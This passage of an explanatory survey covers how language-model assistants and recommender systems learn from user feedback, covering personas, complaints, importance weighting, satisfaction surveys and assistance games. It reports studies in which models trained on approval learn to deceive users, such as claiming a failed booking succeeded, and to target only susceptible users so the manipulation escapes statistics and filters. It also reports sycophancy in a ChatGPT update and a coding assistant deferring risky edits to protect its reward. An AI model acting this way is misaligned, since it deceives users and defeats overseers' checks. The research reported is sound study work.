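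Many requests are never followed by a complaint. For these, the second version of the method uses a language model to read the user's messages from earlier conversations and list up to five points about the answers that person seems to like. Jin and colleagues call this list a persona. The assistant writes 64 answers to a request, and a ready-made reward model scores them given the persona. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form the pair.

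For example, an answer with statistics will tend to score higher for a user who has often asked for figures and sources, but might score lower for one who wants things kept simple. In both versions, the assistant is also given the persona during training, so it can learn to answer the same question differently for different people.

Users seem to want different things. In a sample of 5,000, about 50% preferred detailed answers and 36% preferred concise ones. About 60% wanted expert-level knowledge, and 24% wanted something a beginner could follow. An assistant that always followed the most common preference would disappoint many of the other users. These preferences, like the personas, are a language model's guesses from the conversations, and the users never confirmed them.

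### How much the users added

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on conversations from 1,268 users. They then tested it on conversations they had held back from 100 users. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, judged whether its answers were better than ChatGPT's original ones. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test that compares a model's answers with reference answers and corrects for length. The numbers are the percentages of comparisons that the trained model won:

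| Training | Fits the user's persona | Better overall for the user | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Answers rewritten without the user's reply | 52.5 | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Answers rewritten with the user's reply | 54.6 | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Reward that ignores the persona | 52.7 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Reward that uses the persona | 61.0 | 51.3 | 77.9 |

The model scored 77.9% on AlpacaEval when its reward took the persona into account and 77.0% when it did not. Knowledge of the individual users therefore added less than one point, which is perhaps unsurprising because AlpacaEval has no individual users to satisfy. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on users' requests with a good reward model.

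The two middle columns are a fairer test of what users contribute. Using a person's reply improved the answers overall by 5.7 points, and using the persona improved their fit to that person by 8.3 points. These gains are smaller but meaningful, and they support the argument that an assistant has to learn what individuals want.

The judge had no contact with those individuals either, and relied on a persona that a language model had written from the user's old messages, with the same instructions as in training. If such summaries tend to misrepresent people in some way, an assistant could learn the same error and score higher for it. Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to compare answers, and these people preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But they didn't compare the trained models with the ones whose training had ignored the user, so the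 comparisons don't show how much the personas and complaints helped.

Before training on the rewrites, the researchers used the reward model to remove unpromising examples, including any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer. In the tests on real users' conversations, the gain was 23.4 points with this filter and only 2.5 without it. Users' complaints were therefore useful mainly after filtering, but the filter could easily remove feedback from someone with an unusual but reasonable wish.

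The variety of users also mattered. A model that learned from 1,268 people did better than one that learned from the same amount of data from ten. This makes sense if the aim is to recognise many different tastes, since data from ten people reflects only their tastes, however much they talk.

In a separate experiment, feedback on mathematics raised the average accuracy on four tests of reasoning from 26.5% to 31.8%. Two of the tests covered science and other subjects, so the benefit extended beyond mathematics. But the feedback came from simulated users: a program took faulty solutions that people had checked step by step and produced comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." An ordinary user stuck on a difficult problem often can't tell which step is wrong. The experiment also didn't test how much the model improved by revising its solutions without the comments, so some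 of the improvement may have come from the extra practice.

The researchers had also altered the ordinary conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's words, they had Llama write new replies to the users' messages. If a user had complained that ChatGPT's answer was too short, the complaint would stay in the data even if Llama's new answer was long, and the method would then treat a good answer as the worse one.

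More importantly, the assistant learned from a fixed collection of past conversations, and no user talked to it while it was learning. The experiment therefore couldn't show how people would respond to an assistant that adapts to them, or what the assistant would learn from those responses. Jin and colleagues expect large gains from continuous learning, but they didn't test it.

### Why users' replies are hard to learn from

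Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had tried something similar a few months earlier, with less success. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, they collected conversations in which users had objected to an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers, either with the user's objection included or with only the original request, and then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers.

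The models took two tests. MT-Bench consists of 80 short exercises that people wrote for the purpose, and WildBench consists of longer and more complicated requests from real users. In each cell, the first score is for training without the objections and the second is for training with them:

| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
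| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Training on the objections improved the models on most of the short exercises but made them worse at all of the complicated requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess at unstated wishes. This guessing could help when a question is vague, but it interferes when the user has already given detailed instructions.

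Finding the feedback is also difficult. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and tested GPT-4o-mini on them. Even with improved instructions, it correctly classified only 55% of the messages as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. A model that learns from automatically labelled conversations will therefore learn from many messages that weren't complaints.

The poor results don't necessarily contradict those of Jin and colleagues, whose unfiltered examples also barely helped. Their model did better when it learned from pairs of answers than when it imitated only the better answer in each pair.

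In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) offer another explanation. They argue that users' feedback does improve answers, but that the language models judging them often miss the improvement. To test this, they took good answers to difficult questions and inserted a single error into each, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential condition. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a comment explaining how to fix it.

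With the comment, a large model corrected 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without it. A small model improved more, from 42.7% to 77.9%, because it found far fewer of the errors by itself. Even being told only that the answer was wrong helped somewhat.

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with the comment had fixed the error, and had another strong model pick the better of the two answers. For the large model's answers, it picked the correct one just 54.6% of the time. It often picked an answer with better style that still contained the mistake. Any evaluation that uses a judge that fails to detect corrections will miss this benefit of feedback. The WildBench scores also came from a language model, so they may understate the value of users' objections.

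The evidence from real conversations is weaker. With the user's feedback, the large model resolved 89% of the issues instead of 70%, and the small one 53% instead of 26%. But here an issue mostly counted as resolved if the answer did what the user had asked, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the request. People who checked the automatic judge's verdicts also often disagreed with them. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this feedback, so they haven't shown that a better judge would remove the harm Liu and colleagues found.

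Liu and colleagues also found a possible explanation. A language model estimated that only 48% of the feedback in real conversations would apply to everyone asking the same question. Much of the rest was personal. In their example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A general assistant that learns from this exchange might start giving everyone vegan recipes, which would help that user next time but be wrong for most people. They trained one model for all users and gave it no information about who was asking, so it couldn't distinguish personal preferences from feedback that applied to everyone.

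In a conversation, a user can be a teacher in one message and the environment in the next. When they correct a date, they are teaching, because the date is wrong no matter who the user is. When they ask for a vegan version, they are telling the assistant about themselves. The two messages may be worded similarly, but the assistant should apply the correction to everyone and the dietary request only to that user.

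### When approval becomes the goal

Praise seems simpler to use than complaints, because a thumbs-up button produces a number with no message to interpret, and a company can collect many of these ratings. But people also approve of things that an assistant shouldn't do. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one of their two collections, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get the assistant to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. An assistant trained on this praise would learn to comply with such requests more often.

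Su's reward model could handle careless ratings because it treated them as random noise. That assumption fails when people's errors lean in the same direction. If users tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, more ratings will only raise the probability the model assigns to agreeable answers being good.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. A booking assistant, for instance, could get a good rating by claiming that a failed booking had gone through, because the user rated it before finding out.

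More worryingly, the models could learn whom to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. This is to be expected, because a policy responds to its situation, which includes clues about the user. It can gain approval by manipulating the 2% without losing any by treating the other 98% well.

Manipulation of a few susceptible users would also be hard to spot in a company's statistics. Suppose 80% of users normally approve of an answer, and manipulation raises approval to 100% among the 2% who are susceptible. Overall approval then rises to 80.4%, which looks like a small improvement. A check of a hundred random conversations would include about two with susceptible users, and a reviewer might not see anything wrong with either.

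The researchers tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. If the filter catches only obvious manipulation, the subtler kind still earns approval, so the model keeps learning it.

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate. The experiments therefore don't measure how many real people would reward manipulation or how quickly a commercial assistant would learn it. They do show that manipulation can emerge without anyone intending it, when the algorithm works as designed and the reward is one a company might reasonably collect.

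### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed that it had become excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

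The update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

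An invented example shows how a helpful signal could have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 1.2 to 1.15. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.6 to 1.4. The change happens when the weight of the ratings passes 0.6, so an extra reward can seem harmless at a low weight and change the model's behaviour at a slightly higher one.

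OpenAI can't be sure how much the ratings contributed. The update also included newer data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company thought each of these had looked beneficial by itself. It didn't publish an experiment that trained the same update without the ratings, so the episode fits the theory that approval encourages flattery but isn't a controlled test of it.

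The failure of the safeguards is better documented. The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as reasons to stop a release.

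A trial with users was unlikely to reveal this fault, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. People who prefer to hear that their plans are brilliant will also prefer the flattering version in a trial. The warning came from people who judged the answers on something other than how much they enjoyed them.

### Learning from users every few hours

OpenAI trained the faulty version before releasing it, and could go back to the old one when people complained. The cycle is much shorter for Cursor's programming assistant, which can learn from its current users every few hours. Unlike in Jin's experiment, users respond to the version that is learning. Their complaints can quickly lead to a correction, but a new fault can also reach users before anyone has studied it for long.

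One of Cursor's reward signals is whether users keep the assistant's code. Flattery is probably less effective at raising this signal than at earning a thumbs-up, because programmers have to work with the code they keep and need it to run. Even so, the assistant learned to protect its reward by putting off risky edits.

Cursor's trial of a new version, like OpenAI's trial, measured the same kinds of reactions that the assistant learns from. A better check would be for independent programmers to review a sample of the assistant's code a month later and record how much of it had needed repair.

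## Recommender systems that learn from clicks, watch time and surveys

People who open YouTube often haven't asked for anything, unlike a programmer who asks an assistant for code and then deletes it. The recommender system has to pick a few videos out of millions, and it learns from what people do next.

Recommendation fits the reinforcement learning loop well. The state is the user's history and details such as the time of day and the device. The action is a list of items to show. The reward depends on what the user then does, such as clicking on a video or watching it for ten minutes.

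A recommender system's environment is its users, because a video is only a good recommendation if somebody wants to watch it. The system can't learn without people, so there is no baseline for measuring how much they speed up its learning. How much it can learn from recorded behaviour matters in practice, because every new trial means showing a real person something they may not like.

### Learning from an older policy's records

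In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues describe a system used at YouTube. A neural network condenses a user's history into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for each video. The better the match, the more likely the policy is to choose that video. The reward reflects activities such as clicks and watch time, and a recommendation that the user doesn't click has a reward of 0. The system adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a video also gets credit for what the user watches afterwards.

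The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, makes each recommended video more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed, much as COACH does with a trainer's feedback. But it is designed to learn from videos that the current policy chose. YouTube's records come from earlier versions of the policy and from other recommenders that work differently. If those systems constantly showed a dull video, it will still have collected a lot of watch time.

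Off-policy correction deals with this by multiplying each record by an importance weight:

new policy's probability of choosing the video / old policy's probability of choosing it

Suppose the old policy made 100 recommendations from two videos, and the new policy currently chooses each of them half the time:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Times the old policy showed it | 90 | 10 |
| Minutes watched each time | 1 | 3 |
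| Total minutes on record | 90 | 30 |
| Importance weight | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |
| Total minutes after weighting | 50 | 150 |

Without the weights, A has three times as much watch time as B, so the learner would end up recommending A 75% of the time. With the weights, B has three times as much watch time as A, as it would if both had been shown equally often.

Chen and colleagues simulated a harsher case, with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that chose the worst item ten times as often as the best. According to their formula, the uncorrected learner ends up choosing the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst. It averages 5.5 points, the same as choosing at random. With the correction, it learned to choose the best item.

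YouTube had no record of how likely each past recommendation had been, partly because several recommenders supplied the data. The system therefore uses past choices to estimate how likely that mix of recommenders was to show each video to a user in a given state.

The exact correction also multiplies the weights of all the later choices in a sequence. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a few unusual users can dominate the learning. Chen and colleagues leave out the weights of the later choices, which introduces a small error but makes the learning much steadier. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a newer method that multiplies the weights over several steps, also for a recommender that can only learn from recorded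 sessions.

Even a single weight can be too large. If the old policy showed a video to one user in 10,000 and the new one would show it to one in 100, the weight is 100, so one person who fell asleep with the video running would count as 100 viewers. YouTube's system capped the weights at e³, or about 20.

### Choosing a whole page

YouTube shows several videos at once. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on the best video gives little guidance on what to show alongside it.

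Suppose the system fills a page by drawing K times from the policy and removing repeats. If each draw picks a certain video with probability π, the video appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Training should raise this probability instead of π itself, which means multiplying each update by

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With K at 16 and π at 1%, the video appears on 15% of pages and the multiplier is about 14, so a good video's probability rises quickly. With π at 20%, the video already appears on 97% of pages and the multiplier is only 0.56. Raising π further would achieve little, and the smaller updates allow other good videos to become more likely too.

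Chen and colleagues simulated a page with room for two items, chosen from one worth 10 points, one worth 9, and eight worth 1 each. The ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the 10-point item. The correction for whole pages split it between the 10-point and 9-point items, at roughly 60% and 40% according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), whose figures were read off the chart.

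The method assumes that people use at most one item per page and that an item's value doesn't depend on the others. These assumptions make the calculation manageable, but the second can be wrong. For example, someone who sees six clips of the same football goal probably needs only one.

Chen and colleagues tested each change on live traffic:

| Change | Time spent watching | Number of videos watched |
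|---|---|---|
| Learning from some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Adding the importance weight | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adding the correction for whole pages | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | not reported |

The importance weight also nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Each successful change became part of the baseline for testing the next one, so the gains can't simply be added up.

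All these tests compared versions of the same learner, so they don't show what reinforcement learning adds to a simpler recommender. It is also unclear what the gains meant for viewers. Chen and colleagues took it as a sign of greater enjoyment when people watched more videos in about the same time, but also called it a better experience when people then watched slightly fewer videos for longer. Both interpretations are possible, but people would also get through more videos in the same time if they abandoned disappointing ones sooner.

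### A reward for coming back

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) uses a more delayed reward. Its agent, RLUR, tries to shorten the time until a user of the Chinese video app Kuaishou next opens the app.

RLUR sets the weights that an app uses to rank videos. Eight existing models predict different responses to each video, such as a long view, a like or a comment. RLUR gives each prediction a weight between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. Suppose one video scores 0.8 for watch time and 0.1 for follows, and another scores 0.5 and 0.3. With both weights at 1, the first video ranks higher, with a total of 0.9 against 0.8. If the weight for follows rises to 2, the second has the higher total, 1.1 against 1.0.

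Cai and colleagues apply the discount factor once per session rather than once per request, because a session can contain many requests for new videos. With a discount of 0.95 per request, a user's return after a 50-request session would count for only about 8% of its full value at the start of the session.

People also come back for reasons unrelated to the videos, such as a free weekend or a big news story. To reduce this noise, RLUR divides the actual return time by the predicted one. If the prediction is 10 hours and the user returns after 5, the result is 0.5. Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so RLUR uses a separate policy for them. Because a return may take days, the agent also learns from watch time and interactions in the meantime.

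In a simulation based on Kuaishou's data, users returned after an average of 2.001 days with an agent that considered only the next return, 1.961 days with one that also considered later returns, and 1.892 days with the full method.

Cai and colleagues then compared RLUR on the live app with cross-entropy search, a general optimisation method. After about 100 days, people using the app with RLUR opened it 0.45% more often than those with cross-entropy search, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and the share returning the next day was 0.053% higher. Cai and colleagues say this last gain, though small, is well above the threshold for statistical significance on a platform of this size.

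They say that retention reflects satisfaction. It's probably a better indicator than a click, since someone who feels cheated by a misleading title may stay away. But people also come back out of habit, and the experiment didn't measure whether they were glad they came back.

### Asking viewers if they were satisfied

Clicks and watch time are attractive mainly because people provide them without extra effort. Some designs provide only one of these signals. *KuaiRand* (2022) explains that videos play automatically on Kuaishou's most commonly used screen, so there are no clicks to record and view time becomes important. But someone may watch a video for a long time because they loved it or because they were waiting for it to get to the point.

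In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined over two million ratings of one to five stars. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But people who had finished the same proportion often gave very different ratings, so watch time alone doesn't reflect much of what they thought.

It is hard to reward the recommender directly for good ratings because only about one in thousands of interactions comes with a rating. Only about 2% of people answer the surveys, and the system can't ask about everything they watch. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict how likely a user was to be satisfied with each item they had used, counting four or five stars as satisfied. Su and colleagues similarly predicted callers' ratings of telephone calls.

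Most ratings were high, so a network could be right most of the time by predicting that everyone was satisfied. To prevent this, the researchers gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real proportions of ratings. They also trained the recommender on engagement alone until the predictions were good enough to use.

The reward multiplies engagement by predicted satisfaction. At first this reduced unsatisfying viewing but didn't significantly increase satisfying viewing. Simple multiplication may be too weak because a long video can get a higher reward than a shorter, more satisfying one. For example, a 20-minute video with a 60% chance of satisfying the user gets a reward of 20 × 0.6 = 12, while a 10-minute video with a 90% chance gets 10 × 0.9 = 9. The researchers got better results by setting the reward to 0 whenever the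 predicted chance was below 75%, which would give the longer video no reward.

They tested this for over a month on a large commercial platform, against the same recommender with a reward based only on engagement:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfied engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One-star and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
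| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissed recommendations | −3.03% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had too few survey answers to measure satisfaction directly, so they used predictions from a model separate from the one in the reward. If both models learned from the same kind of survey, they may share its biases. For example, people may be more willing to answer when they enjoyed something. The likes, dislikes and dismissals are more convincing because neither the reward nor the satisfaction network used them.

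The changes are modest, and a rating for one video doesn't capture everything a viewer might care about. Someone could give five stars to each of 40 videos and still wish they had stopped after the tenth. The model that predicts satisfaction is also a reward model, so a recommender that optimises its predictions too hard may learn to exploit its errors.

A later version of the paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), reports the same live results. Survey answers are also scarce elsewhere. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" as a training signal, but fewer than 2% of people click on the questionnaire.

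### What Twitter users said they wanted

If engagement is a good measure of what people want, they should prefer the posts that an engagement-based algorithm picks for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

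In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised timeline while hiding the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

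Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated above a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, which corresponds to a higher rating about 45% of the time.

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline. The company would have concluded from this behaviour that people preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but when people were asked about individual tweets, they showed only a slight preference for them.

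The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and reading them made people feel worse about those opponents. But they made people slightly happier, so the algorithm wasn't simply choosing unpleasant tweets.

Users deliberately choose which accounts to follow, so the comparison with recent tweets from those accounts helps separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices. The separation isn't perfect, because users also discover some of these accounts through the algorithm.

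Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

This complicates the case for giving people what they say they want. A person may sincerely prefer not to see opposing views, and a recommender that respects that preference could leave them less informed about their opponents. In a further test, the researchers chose the less hostile tweets among those with the same rating. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

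The third timeline was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. With a larger choice, people might have selected more civil tweets from their opponents. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated tweets at a single point in time, so we can't tell from the audit whether the algorithm changed anyone's views permanently. Milli and colleagues point to a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on polarisation after up to three months.

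The audit examined engagement as a target and didn't test reinforcement learning in particular. A system that plans further ahead raises another problem.

### Making people easier to please

Suppose someone watches six minutes of a documentary on each visit. If the recommender shows them angry political clips instead, they watch only three minutes on each of the first two visits, but then get hooked and watch nine minutes on every later visit. Over ten visits, they would watch 60 minutes of documentaries or 2 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 78 minutes of political clips. A recommender that maximises watch time on only the next visit will choose documentaries, but one that maximises total watch time can do better by changing what the person likes.

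A recommender can earn more reward by changing a person's tastes, because the reward measures how well the videos match those tastes at the time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with simulated users, who gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see. If a recommender keeps showing them one kind of item, they come to like it more. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable and therefore easier to engage.

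A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed nearly everyone's tastes towards the same point. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement did the same, but less strongly.

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues scored each item a user chose in three ways: by the user's tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if all recommendations had been random. Random recommendations are a rough substitute for having no recommender.

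| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that would not have appealed to users at the start.

The recommender in the last row had a different reward, which gave all three scores equal weight. It did well on the two added measures because it was optimising them, but its engagement was about 30% lower than that of the ordinary long-term recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that considers a 0.85% increase in watch time a success might disagree.

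A company can't look up its users' real tastes as the researchers could in the simulation. The researchers propose training a model on past recommendations and choices, then using it to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it. The predictions were too optimistic about the ordinary long-term recommender, but they still ranked it below the one with the penalty. Training a recommender on users simulated by this model also worked, though it reduced engagement by about 14%.

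The method depends on knowing how people's choices relate to their tastes, and the researchers chose a setting in which changing those tastes would increase the learner's reward. Their results show that this incentive exists and that a learner can act on it, but not how often this happens on real platforms. A learner has more opportunity to change tastes when its rewards extend further into the future. The YouTube system added up rewards over a few hours, which leaves little time to change someone's tastes. RLUR considers many sessions, since a return 20 sessions ahead still counts for more than a third of its full value.

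A penalty for changing tastes can also prevent good changes. People learn to enjoy jazz or difficult novels, and many are glad that someone introduced them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), the learner is meant to exploit its influence on users. The simulated users also develop new interests from what they read or watch, but their satisfaction depends entirely on the quality of the content, so guiding them towards better content helps them. Watch time doesn't show which changes in taste are improvements, so on a real platform somebody has to decide.

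### Feeds built from people's own words

Language models let recommender systems ask people in advance what they want. A system can read a request for "news about my city council, without the arguments" and select posts that fit, instead of inferring an interest in local politics from hundreds of clicks. This would specify the task directly and take much less of a person's time than rating every post.

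In *Bonsai* (2025), participants who built social media feeds this way generally found it a natural way to start. But some preferences were hard to put into words, and some participants wanted to show the system posts they liked or disliked instead. Christiano and colleagues likewise relied on examples when they had people compare clips of a backflip instead of describing one. Some *Bonsai* participants didn't feel a need for the new controls, and some already felt in control of their ordinary engagement-based feeds.

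People also forget to mention things. Someone who asks for news about a football team may not say whether they want transfer rumours, jokes or posts that reveal the score before they have watched the match. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues used guided interviews to try to find such gaps. They built some feeds for the social network Bluesky from the interviews and others from descriptions that participants had written themselves. Participants significantly preferred the feeds based on interviews.

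This is good evidence that helping people express what they want leads to a better feed. However, it compares two ways of asking them, so we can't tell from it whether either feed would beat one that had learned from the same person's clicks. The result might also change after a month, since people may ask for serious journalism and then find that they skip it after a long day at work. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) notes that hardly any published research has followed how users' experience of recommender systems develops over time.

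*PILOT* (2025), a feed-building system for Bluesky, gives users several ways to control their feeds. In two studies, people used quick reactions to adjust the feed while browsing, and written rules and requests when they wanted to specify something carefully. They also benefited from being able to inspect and correct the preferences the system had recorded. Someone who follows an election closely in October may be tired of politics by December, and deleting a recorded preference is easier than ignoring political posts until the recommender stops showing them.

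## A building assistant that must infer what its user wants

Someone busy with a task may not want to stop and describe it, but their actions give clues to their goal. A player who lays a row of stone blocks in the computer game Minecraft is probably starting a wall. An assistant that recognises this early can finish the wall, but a wrong guess creates extra work.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goal by looking for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) derives a reward for language models from examples of good responses, using a small classifier that learns to distinguish those examples from the model's own responses.

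A robot could watch a person, fit a reward function to what it sees and then maximise that function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with this plan. First, if a person makes coffee every morning, the robot may learn to want coffee for itself, when it should bring the person coffee. Making the person's reward the robot's objective easily fixes this. Second, the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would alone. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot never asks what a button does.

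### A shared reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine has only a probability for each possible θ, and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both try to maximise the discounted sum of the shared reward. Nobody has to reward the person for teaching or the machine for asking questions, because both can increase that sum.

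A small example shows why a person might change their behaviour to teach a robot. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. If the person makes the two most valuable items, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Making one of each is best whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

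In simulations with 500 random reward functions, robots also did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. On a map with two valuable areas, the teaching demonstration visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

### Tea or coffee

The advantage of staying uncertain is easiest to see in a single decision. An assistant is making a drink for someone who wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and asking a question costs 1. If the assistant makes tea at once, the expected value is

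0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, the value is 10 − 1 = 9.

A system that fits a reward first and optimises it afterwards would make tea without asking. If it settles on the most likely reward, tea is worth 10 and asking a question only lowers the total reward. If it averages the two possible rewards, tea is worth 2 and coffee −2, and asking still only lowers the total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting on the average is the best policy once the machine can't learn anything more. Acting that way is a mistake while the person is still there to ask.

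Asking stops being worthwhile once the assistant is confident enough. If the more likely drink has probability p, making it immediately is worth 20p − 10 points, which reaches the 9 points expected from asking first when p is 0.95. In general, a question is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 20(1 − p), the chance of a mistake times the 20 points a mistake loses. At 60% confidence, the assistant should accept a penalty of up to 8 points.

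Asking is less useful when answers are unreliable. In this example, the answer has to be right more than 65% of the time for the question to be worth asking. Asking is more useful when a preference lasts, because one answer can guide many choices. When the assistant is already 97% confident about what the person wants, a question saves only 0.6 points on one drink, but 4.2 points over a week if the person always wants the same thing.

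The burden a question places on the user is the hardest quantity to estimate, since the same interruption may be trivial at breakfast and infuriating during a phone call. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to ask questions under different limits on interaction and measures both the quality of the results and the burden on users.

### Building a house without the plan

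A real assistant usually has to consider more than two possible goals. Most early assistance games had about ten or fewer, because finding the best policy under uncertainty takes so much computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor, but the games were still small.

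In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each containing either air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees a house as a transparent blueprint and has to build it. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the blueprint or ask questions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

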